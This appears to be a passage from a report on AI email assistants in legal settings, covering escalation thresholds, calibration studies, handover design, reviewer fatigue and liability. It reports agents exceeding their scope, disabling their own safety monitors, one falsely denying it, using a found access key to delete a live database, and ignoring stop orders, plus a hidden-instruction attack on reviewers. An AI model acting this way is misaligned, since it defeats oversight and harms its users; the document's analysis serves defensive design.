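The MIT agents let users set their own thresholds. LookOut came with defaults, and users could change either the values assigned to outcomes or the thresholds. This worked because the same person saved the time and bore the consequences of mistakes. In a company, the mailbox's owner saves the reviewing time, but the company bears the loss from a bad concession, so an owner who sets the threshold alone has a reason to set it too low.

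Anthropic's later plugins have the legal team set the threshold. The set-up interview for one of them, *litigation-legal*, covers the company's appetite for risk, the size of loss it considers material, and who has authority to settle. The team can also supply the company's own matrix of severity and likelihood, or use the default three-by-three grid. If a team multiplies the levels in that grid, a grave but remote risk and a trivial but likely one will both score 3, which is the same problem as before.

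People don't always know their own limits, so Anthropic's *cold-start-interview*, which sets up the plugin for commercial contracts, asks for five to ten recently signed agreements, or preferably 20, along with any existing escalation matrix. It then notes where the signed terms differ from the positions the lawyers described. For example, a general counsel might say that the company never accepts unlimited liability, even though four of its last ten contracts include it. A person has to decide whether the stated position is stricter than the real one or the company has been careless, because an assistant that copied past practice could treat careless terms as policy.

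It makes sense for the general counsel to estimate the cost of legal mistakes, the finance director the cost of commercial ones, and the mailbox's owner the value of their own time. Rough figures are enough for serious matters. Whether a concession costs $100,000 or $300,000, the threshold is above 0.999 and the email needs a trigger. Precision matters more for small mistakes. Correcting the estimated cost of a misbooked meeting from $120 to $60 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

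The threshold should also depend on how much a mistake would cost. When a review costs $30, a single cut-off of 0.85 would be right only for mistakes that cost $200, even if SwiftCase's score were a true probability.

### Revising the threshold from logs

To revise a threshold, a company needs a record of each reply, the assistant's confidence in it, and whether the reply was right. Shaikh recommends keeping the confidence estimate separate from the costs. If the lawyer's hourly rate goes up, the company can then recalculate the threshold in seconds without retraining anything. The recorded estimates also let an auditor see, for example, that the assistant sent a reply it had given a 22% chance of being right.

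The basic check is to group replies by confidence and count the correct ones. Suppose the assistant gave 200 meeting replies a confidence of about 77%, and 140 of them, or 70%, were right. It appears overconfident by seven points. With 200 replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%, so the company can be fairly sure that the assistant is overconfident, but not by how much.

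An assistant that is well calibrated on average can still fail to escalate its mistakes. For example, two assistants might each draft replies to 100 meeting emails and get 80 right. The first always reports 80% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but above the 0.75 threshold, so it sends all 20 mistakes, at a cost of $2,400. The second reports 95% confidence in 80 replies, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence in the other 20, of which four are right. It escalates those 20 for $600 and sends only four mistakes, which cost $480. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), because it captures this difference between the assistants. The first scores 0.16 and the second 0.07, where lower is better.

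The logs also contain a reviewer's verdict on every escalated email, but they contain one on a sent reply only if somebody complains. Somebody therefore has to check a random sample of all sent replies, including those that nobody has questioned.

Early agents got feedback more easily. Maes and Kozierok's agent could list everything it had done on its own, and the user could tell it not to do something again. LookOut learned from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. An assistant can still learn quickly from scheduling mistakes, because people notice them within days. But if a reply mistakenly concedes a contract term, people may not notice until the two companies argue about the contract a year later, and until then the log will show the reply as correct.

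## How reliably do assistants know when to escalate?

AI models often misjudge when to escalate, and different models err in different ways, so a company can't assume that an assistant will apply the threshold the company has worked out. The most detailed evidence is the experiment DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran to accompany their formula. Its tasks don't include email, and much stronger models are now in use. Those models do better on related tests, but agents running on them have still done things their users never asked for.

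### Eight models and five kinds of decision

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. In a fifth task, which the researchers used only as a side check, the models predicted whom people would want a driverless car to save in a crash.

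Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction with one sentence of reasoning. It usually received a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose to act on it or pass the case to a person. The hint separates the model's confidence in its prediction from the level it needs to act.

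Every model escalated less often as the accuracy given in the hint rose, but some needed far higher accuracy than others before they stopped escalating most cases. The researchers calculated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. The last column of this table shows how serious a mistake would have to be to justify that threshold, according to the threshold formula.

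| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No cost is high enough |

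The figures above 100% come from a straight line the researchers fitted to the results. They mean that the model would probably escalate most cases even if the hint were always right.

The researchers had not mentioned costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but they would be wrong for particular kinds of email. A misbooked meeting costs the manufacturer about $120, and a review costs $30. GPT-5-mini would send most meeting replies that had a 60% chance of being right without review, at an expected cost of $48 each. Llama 3.3 would pass most of the meeting replies it could have handled to the general counsel, which would save her little or no work.

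A model's size and maker are poor predictors of its threshold for escalating. The two Qwen models differ by 25 points and OpenAI's two by 38. A company that moves to a larger model from the same maker could therefore change how much mail goes out unreviewed, even if it keeps the same settings.

### Overconfidence

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it had with a 90% hint, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 90%. On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

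GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average: it estimated its accuracy at 80%, and the actual figure was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A mailbox assistant could similarly escalate too many invoices and too few contracts, and the two errors would cancel out in a monthly average. A company should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of email.

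One weakness of the method is that a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt. Several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, instead of falling steadily, so something else probably affected the choice. In the crash task, the six participating models escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas, and the hint made little difference. This is mildly encouraging for email because it suggests that models can recognise some decisions that belong to a person. But a choice about who dies is much easier to recognise as serious than a seller's request to move a test by a week.

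### Telling the model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct the thresholds. They told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and let them reason longer before deciding. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
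| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help the Qwen model, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Both models improved most when they were told how much worse a wrong answer was than escalating and could reason before answering. This is easy to copy in an assistant's instructions. "A wrong meeting reply is four times as bad for us as asking" is likely to work better than "escalate if unsure", at least with a model that reasons before it answers.

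With the combination, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases, although the hint gave it the accuracy figure and it only had to compare that with 75%. The researchers call this near-optimal, which is generous. They also used only 50 scenarios per condition for the runs with extra reasoning, compared with 250 for the others, so differences of a few points mean little.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of one review. The retrained model made almost every decision correctly. It scored 100% on the film task, which the researchers had left out of its training, so it had learned a procedure it could apply to new subjects.

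Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the calculation correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even that score overstates the model's ability. If a mistake is as bad as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always correct. If a mistake is as bad as two reviews, the threshold is 50%, so the same figures lead it to act, which is usually correct too. The made-up figure matters only between those thresholds. When a mistake was as bad as four reviews, as a misbooked meeting is, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

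For common kinds of email, a company can calculate the assistant's accuracy from its logs and include the figure in the assistant's instructions. The logs can't provide this figure for rare and serious emails, so those still need fixed triggers for escalation.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to email. Each task had only two possible answers, while a reply to a supplier can be wrong in many ways. Every mistake within a test carried the same penalty. The models were also predicting what people had chosen, which is quite different from working out what a contract allows.

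### Newer models on a written policy

Stronger models are better at applying a written escalation policy. The closest published test to an email assistant's problem is probably one from customer support. In *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), models read support conversations and judged whether the agent's last reply had followed the escalation policy. The policy required the agent to escalate once a customer had raised the same unresolved problem three times, even in different words, but no sooner. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, was right 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model that answered without reasoning, was right 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

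These models were checking another agent's decision, which can be easier than making the decision. A company could likewise have a second model check each reply before the assistant sends it. At 89% accuracy, though, the checker would misjudge about one reply in nine.

Mazza and Levi improved the results by splitting the policy into narrow questions for the model and using ordinary code to combine the answers. GPT-5.4-nano's score rose to 82%, and that of another inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rose from 72% to 91%. For email, this would mean asking the model separately whether a reply promises anything, gives advice or mentions a client, and having the code block the reply if any answer is yes. The gain could be smaller in legal work, because deciding whether a reply contains a waiver is harder than answering a question that only requires counting.

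Splitting the policy into narrow questions also seems to make the results more consistent. On a different task in *SCOPE*, matching a request to items on a financial dashboard, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs for 37% of the cases. Two cheaper models using the narrow questions did so for 5–7%. If email is similar, an assistant could pass a supplier's message to a lawyer on one run and answer the same message automatically on another.

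### Staying within the task

Developers' own tests focus more on a different failure, in which an agent does more than its user authorised. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks.

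An assistant might be given an impossible task, such as getting a contract signed by Friday when the other side's negotiator is on holiday. To stay within its remit, it would have to report that the task couldn't be done, rather than write to the negotiator's chief executive or accept the last disputed clause to save time. Astra's results suggest that developers can train models to overstep much less often, although half as many flags remained.

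Test scores can also overstate how well a model will behave at work, because the model may reason about how its testers are grading or monitoring it. OpenAI measures this reasoning in its system card for Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but only where the model writes it out.

### Instructions that became permission

Despite its perfect score, Astra was involved in one of two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents in both cases considered whether to keep a safety monitor in place, then treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken it.

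The first agent, which ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, was repairing a testing system on 3 October. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat app. The agent applied that instruction to automatic security alerts too and switched them off.

Something similar could happen with email. On Monday an executive types, "Don't bother legal with this," about a form for a charity dinner. On Thursday a subpoena arrives, and the assistant, which still has Monday's instruction in its history, doesn't forward it to legal. A rule to escalate when confidence is low wouldn't help, because the assistant's confidence is high. The forwarding rule should therefore run in the mail system, where nothing the executive types to the assistant can change it.

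The second agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's monitor to match a reference version it was copying, then told its user that it had not. An email assistant told to "reply the way we did last time" could drop a lawyer from the thread for the same reason, if nobody had copied the lawyer in last time. Given the agent's false denial, a company would also be wiser to check the mail server's log than to ask the assistant what it sent.

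The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents in either case followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. These were coding agents inside an AI company, and there were too few incidents to estimate a rate. The two cases are still worrying for escalation in particular, because the agents asked themselves the right question and then answered it without asking a person.

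Monitoring the assistant helps less with email than with most work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because monitoring can miss problems. It also warns that the monitor runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. With email, the recipient may have read the reply by then.

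### Finding another way in

An agent that hits an obstacle may try to work around it when it should stop and ask. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with its login credentials in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database.

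Mailboxes contain many passwords, links that approve invoices, and links that sign contracts. An assistant limited to drafting cannot send "we accept", but if it can open web pages, it might accept the other side's terms by clicking a link in their email. A company that wants an assistant only to draft should restrict the assistant's web access as well as its ability to send email.

An assistant can overstep without taking a forbidden action. Suppose a company founder asks an assistant to get quotes from three law firms for a dispute with a business partner. The assistant writes one clear, polite email to all three. The founder authorised it to write to each firm, and every sentence is accurate, so the assistant could reasonably be 99% confident about sending it. But each firm can now see which rivals it is bidding against, and if one replies to all with its fee, the founder loses much of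 the benefit of asking three. The mail system could prevent this by limiting each new message to one outside recipient.

### Do general models make bad legal agents?

In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026), Tom Sorell and Josh Kelsall of Warwick University and Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London argue that developers have not made it a priority for general models to follow rules while carrying out users' tasks, and that this results in "rogue" behaviour. The problem matters for lawyers because many use general models instead of specialised legal products.

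The main example is Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who has taught Claude his methods for mergers. The evening before one deal was to close, the buyer's lawyers sent a letter demanding new terms. Claude compared the letter with the agreement and found within minutes that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer's side had already confirmed. Emails then went back and forth through the evening.

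Having Claude draft replies for Shapiro to review is a good and fairly safe use of an assistant. The demand letter had already reached a lawyer, and because Shapiro reviews the replies, a model that didn't strictly follow a rule would only produce a bad draft. The weak point is the review, because Claude saves Shapiro the cost of several associates but leaves one person to catch any mistake late in the evening.

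The argument about training applies better to GPT-5.6 Sol than to its successor, Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, and it believes the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. Both points are reasons not to treat every alarming test as a forecast of what will happen in a law firm. But the agent that removed its monitor in October was running on Astra, so the better training has not solved the problem.

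"Rule-breaking" is also a slightly misleading description of the October incidents, because the first agent applied its instruction about messages far too widely rather than ignoring it. Better obedience might not have helped, and in legal work the rules leave plenty of room for interpretation. California, for example, requires "meaningful" supervision without defining it, so a model that followed every clear rule perfectly would still have to guess what that one requires, or ask.

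O'Keefe (2025) argues that in high-stakes settings, such as government, AI agents should comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements and be loyal to their users only within those limits. An assistant designed this way might refuse to delete emails that a court will want. But the design would not stop it from waiving a late-delivery charge or writing to three law firms at once, because both are legal. Most of what an assistant must not do in a professional's mailbox is forbidden only by the company's own rules, which developers cannot train into it in advance.

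### Testing an assistant on old mail

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju advise organisations to measure how a model escalates before deploying it. For email, a company could take 300 old messages, have a lawyer mark which ones needed escalation, and run the assistant on them with sending turned off.

The overall score would be nearly useless. If 40 of the 300 messages needed a lawyer, an assistant that never escalated anything would still be right about 260 of them, or 87%. The company should count missed escalations separately from unnecessary ones. It should also treat the miss rate with caution, because 40 messages is a small sample. An assistant that catches 38 of them has missed 5%, but its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

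The company should run the test several times to check whether the assistant handles the same message consistently, and repeat it whenever the provider changes the model. A few messages should contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the assistant. Others should need escalation but look as routine as possible. Old mail is especially useful for this, because the company already knows which ordinary messages, such as a friendly question about a delivery date, led to lawsuits.

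## What makes a handover to a professional work?

A handover works when the email reaches someone who can decide, early enough and with the right documents, and that person reads it properly. An assistant that detects every trigger for a handover can still send the email to the wrong person or leave out the deadline. The reviewer may also fail to read it properly, and recent experiments on how people check AI agents' work have been discouraging.

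### A customer threatens to sue

Suppose the manufacturer's sales director receives this email at 4:40 p.m. on a Thursday: "The sealing units you delivered in October have failed twice and cost us $180,000. Unless you confirm by noon on Monday that you will cover this, we will start proceedings."

The assistant recognises a threat of a lawsuit, which is a trigger. The *legal-response* instructions from Anthropic then give it five steps:

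1. Stop, and produce no standard reply.
2. Alert the user.
3. Explain which trigger it found and why that matters.
4. Recommend a recipient, such as senior counsel or an outside firm.
5. Offer a draft, clearly marked for counsel's review only.

These steps suit a lawyer who has just asked for a draft and is at the screen. When the assistant works in a mailbox, the user is the sales director, who may be on a plane, and the steps leave out four things that matter in that setting.

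The alert needs to include the deadline. Noon on Monday leaves only one full working day, and a professional who sees only "potential litigation" could easily leave the alert until Monday afternoon. Anthropic tells the assistant to track deadlines and offer calendar reminders, but only for replies the assistant writes.

The steps also omit what the assistant has already sent. Suppose the customer reported the first failure on Tuesday and the assistant replied on its own, "Sorry about this. We'll make it right." A lawyer who doesn't know about that reply may deny all responsibility on Friday, and the customer's lawyer will point out the contradiction.

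The steps also don't preserve the original email. Anthropic's "do not delete" wording appears in a template for notifying employees of a legal hold, and somebody has to decide to send that notice. The assistant itself has to stop deleting emails before then. It should also pass on the original email, because a summary or forwarded copy can lose attachments and the technical record of when the message arrived.

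Finally, the steps end with an offer, and nothing happens if nobody takes it up. A better handover note might read:

> Harlan Foods is threatening to sue and wants an answer by noon on Monday. It claims $180,000 for two failures of the sealing units (order 4471). An automatic reply sent on Tuesday said, "Sorry about this. We'll make it right." The original email, contract and delivery records are attached. Deletion is turned off for this customer. You can take this by replying "mine". If no one has taken it by 6 p.m., it goes to Priya Shah.

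*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that hands over in a similar way. The employee who takes over sees the customer's question, the earlier conversation, the reply the system attempted and the evidence it had found.

The assistant's draft should come last in the handover, perhaps behind a link. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. The same may happen in legal work. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a study in which law students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made them worse by accepting AI revisions. A lawyer who reads the customer's email and the contract first has something to compare the draft with.

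### Choosing the recipient

The recipient needs the right licence, no conflict of interest, the authority to decide, and no part in the complaint.

Suppose the contract sends disputes to the courts of Ohio, and the manufacturer's in-house counsel is licensed in New York. She can normally advise her employer on what to do next, but an Ohio court would expect a lawyer licensed there, or one it has specially admitted, to defend the case. It is still sensible to send her the handover note first, but the note should say where the contract sends disputes so that she can find an Ohio lawyer sooner.

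Conflicts of interest matter most when the email goes outside the company. The manufacturer's usual firm might also act for Harlan Foods. The firm can check this from the two companies' names, so the assistant should send only those until the firm confirms that it is free to act. If the assistant forwards the whole thread, the firm may end up with confidential information from both sides.

A handover often has to involve two people because the authority to act is split between them. In-house counsel can decide how to answer the claim, but paying $180,000 may need the finance director's approval. One of them should be responsible for the reply, because otherwise each may assume the other is dealing with it.

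An assistant can easily fail the last test because it normally alerts its own user first. Suppose the customer adds, "Your sales director told us these units had been tested at this speed." The sales director is now a witness and may be at fault, so the note should reach counsel regardless of the sales director's settings. The same applies to an accusation against a chief executive. If the complaint is about the general counsel, it should go to the chair of the audit committee or to an outside firm that the board has chosen in advance.

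An assistant shouldn't work out from job titles who should receive a handover. It should use a company list that names a recipient and a deputy for each trigger, and someone should update that list when people go on leave.

### What to tell the customer meanwhile

A safe holding reply to Harlan Foods would be:

> We have received your email of Thursday about order 4471. This message only confirms receipt and does not respond to the points you raised.

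An unsafe one sounds much kinder:

> We're sorry that the faulty units caused you these losses. Our lawyers are looking into it and will come back to you by Monday with a solution.

Calling the units "faulty" admits that they were defective, and writing "caused you these losses" admits that the defect, rather than the customer's own maintenance, stopped production. Writing "by Monday" commits the company to the customer's deadline, and "a solution" hints at payment. An expression of sympathy such as "We're sorry to hear you've had trouble" concedes little, although a cautious lawyer might still remove it.

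A language model asked for a polite reply to an angry customer tends to write something like the unsafe version, so the safe wording should be a fixed template. A lawyer should approve even this acknowledgement before it goes out, as with any formal notice. The approval takes a few seconds, and Harlan Foods loses nothing by hearing back on Friday morning instead of Thursday evening.

### When nobody answers

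The company can set the timetable by working back from the deadline. For this email, in-house counsel might have until 6 p.m. on Thursday to take the matter, and her deputy until 9 a.m. on Friday. After that the assistant tries the general counsel, and at noon on Friday it alerts a duty manager who can call an outside firm. The assistant should stop escalating only when someone explicitly accepts the matter, because people open emails they have no time to deal with. The later alerts should go by phone or text, since an unread inbox probably caused the delay.

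The assistant shouldn't gain authority as a deadline approaches. If no one has responded by 11:55 on Monday, the assistant still shouldn't answer the claim. The customer could sue at noon, but it could have done that anyway, and a hasty concession might cost $180,000. Missing a court deadline is more dangerous, so escalation should start sooner and include more people when there is one.

The assistant must also treat a lawyer's refusal as final. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software professionals, one interviewee had refused several of an agent's permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. If counsel rejects a reply to Harlan Foods, the assistant shouldn't rewrite it and ask the sales director to approve it instead.

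### Should the model or the program decide?

In Wu and colleagues' system, a language model can signal that a customer needs a person, but ordinary program code determines whether to hand over the conversation. The code tracks, for example, how many clarifying questions the customer has received and whether they have requested a person. As a result, a single keyword doesn't trigger a handover, and the model can't keep a customer answering questions indefinitely.

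A later review of conversations judged the new system right 89.52% of the time, compared with 79.00% for the older one. These figures cover the whole system. The researchers did not measure handover decisions separately, so the result doesn't show that fixed rules are better than the model at deciding when to call a person.

The design would also need to change to suit legal email. The code can block a handover that the model has flagged, which makes sense when staff time is scarce and most customers want a refund or a password. In a sales director's mailbox, this could leave the assistant handling a threat to sue because the customer had made it only once. The code also resets its counts when the subject changes, so it may treat a customer who complains, asks about an invoice and then complains again as a new case.

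For legal email, either the model or the code should be able to start a handover, and neither should be able to cancel one. Fixed rules in the code reliably catch listed phrases such as "we will start proceedings", while the model may catch unlisted ones such as "we are considering our options".

Code should then enforce the stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

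### Do people catch the mistakes?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the largest test of it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

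An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller at work, because Anthropic published the results to justify making that check the default and the testers had no code of their own to lose. A dangerous command is also easier for software to recognise than an unwise concession. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% should concern anyone who plans to approve drafts for hours at a time.

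Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of its individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans are more open to disagreement, which must explain some of the difference, but the gap also suggests that people read a whole proposal more carefully than one small step. This favours a single complete handover note over a dozen separate prompts.

What the reviewer sees measurably affects how well a handover works. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the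 request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

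Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step, from the log to the statement, may have helped only by chance. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Still, the statement is easy to add. For example, a statement above a draft to Harlan Foods could read, "This reply would accept responsibility for the $180,000."

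Even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of all the requests were unsafe. In a real mailbox, where bad drafts are much rarer, reviewers have less reason to stay alert. Better information also takes an extra 17 seconds per draft, or about 28 minutes a day for a general counsel with 100 daily drafts.

Seniority only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. A partner will probably catch more bad drafts than a trainee, but may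 still miss many.

A handover also depends on how much effort a correction takes and on the reviewer's attitude to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which analyses the experiment, participants with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall, although they also changed more answers that were already right. Email drafts have the same effort problem, because approving one takes one click and rewriting it may take ten minutes. A button that rejects the draft and returns the email to the lawyer's own queue would reduce this difference in effort.

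Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of medical note-writing software, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation of similar systems, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. Speech-recognition errors are common and visible on the page, so editors have good reason to expect them. A lawyer's review is much more like this when she spends six minutes on one threat to sue than when she approves her fortieth scheduling email.

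Omissions are harder for any reviewer to catch. As *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains, a reader can check a citation that appears in a legal draft, but nothing in the draft points to a case or fact that it leaves out. The reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. If the contract limits the manufacturer's liability to the $40,000 price of the order, a well-written draft that never mentions the limit will look complete. For serious email, the lawyer therefore has to read the contract as well as the draft.

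Uncaught AI errors regularly reach the courts. A database described by Scientific American lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts addressed such errors, with 350 to 400 decisions a quarter recently. Some of these cases involve people without lawyers, and nobody knows how many filings contained no errors, so the figures don't give a failure rate.

### At the helm or in the loop?

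If people are poor at checking a stream of outputs, they could set an agent's limits before it starts. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, recommends this to lawyers, who would otherwise wear themselves out checking afterwards. The article sorts tasks into three colours. An agent may do green tasks, such as intake and basic scheduling, by itself. It may prepare yellow ones, such as research memos and demand letters, for a lawyer to verify. It may never act alone on red ones, such as final settlement negotiations.

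The proposal changes less for email than its title suggests. Its checklist still requires a human "release click" before an agent emails a client, opposing counsel or a court, so a law firm that followed it would still review nearly all of its important mail one message at a time. The proposal would change more in the sales director's mailbox, where most messages go to other recipients.

The best argument against setting limits in advance is that people tend not to do it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

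The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that approved everything individually blocked about 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some people approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

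A legal department should do better than this, because it can write narrower rules than "send or publish information" and has more at stake than a participant in an 11-minute simulation. But its staff will also be tempted to answer "ask" to every hard question. "Never" rules have a drawback too, since in Yan's study they stopped 11 actions that the task required along with 31 unrequested ones.

Limits also cover only the situations that the people who set them foresaw. If the assistant sends an email that the limits should have stopped but didn't cover, nobody notices until it has gone. Butler (2026) raises this problem about messages to clients in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*.

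Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the attention and judgment that oversight requires, which is a more serious problem with reviewing every message than boredom. They build on a 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready the operator is to step in when it fails. A lawyer who approves drafts for two years writes few letters of her own, and may gradually get worse at noticing when a draft lacks a liability limit it needs.

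This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers, students and other people who don't review legal email. Mitchell and colleagues still think companies should review AI work, but they want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use, for example by having them do some of the work without AI. Experienced users may partly adapt by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often.

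The two approaches fail on different kinds of email, so a company can use each where it is stronger. Firm limits suit the ordinary mail that nobody will read carefully. They should settle what the assistant may do, with "ask" reserved for messages that a named person has time to read. Careful review suits the few emails like the one from Harlan Foods. In-house counsel can spend six minutes on each of ten such emails in an hour, but doing the same for 100 drafts a day would take her ten hours.

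A company can also test its reviewers, as Anthropic tested its coders. It could occasionally add a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as an admission or a missing liability limit, to the approval queue and count how often reviewers stop it. The system should block the draft from being sent even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know about these tests, because knowing may keep them reading.

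## Who is liable when an assistant exceeds its remit?

When an assistant makes a promise it had no permission to make, the company that uses it usually bears the loss. The company may escape if the outsider had reason to doubt the message, or if someone corrects it before the outsider relies on it. Recovering the money from the software's maker or an insurer is harder. American courts have not settled these questions for email, so lawyers reason from older law about agents, tools and mistakes.

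### "Agreed, we waive the late fee"

Suppose the supplier with the late parts owes the manufacturer $6,000 for each working day of delay, or $60,000 for two weeks. The manufacturer's general counsel has told her AI assistant to handle only scheduling. When the supplier asks her to accept the new date and drop the charge, the assistant replies from her address, above her usual signature, "Agreed, we waive the late fee."

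If a secretary had sent that email, its effect would depend on the secretary's authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done.

Actual authority can be implied. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m., without saying how. If the assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one, it probably has authority to do so, because a reasonable person would think the urgency justified the cost. Similarly, permission to schedule implies permission to suggest another day, but not to give up $60,000. An instruction such as "Sort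 out the delivery date with them, whatever it takes" would be a harder case.

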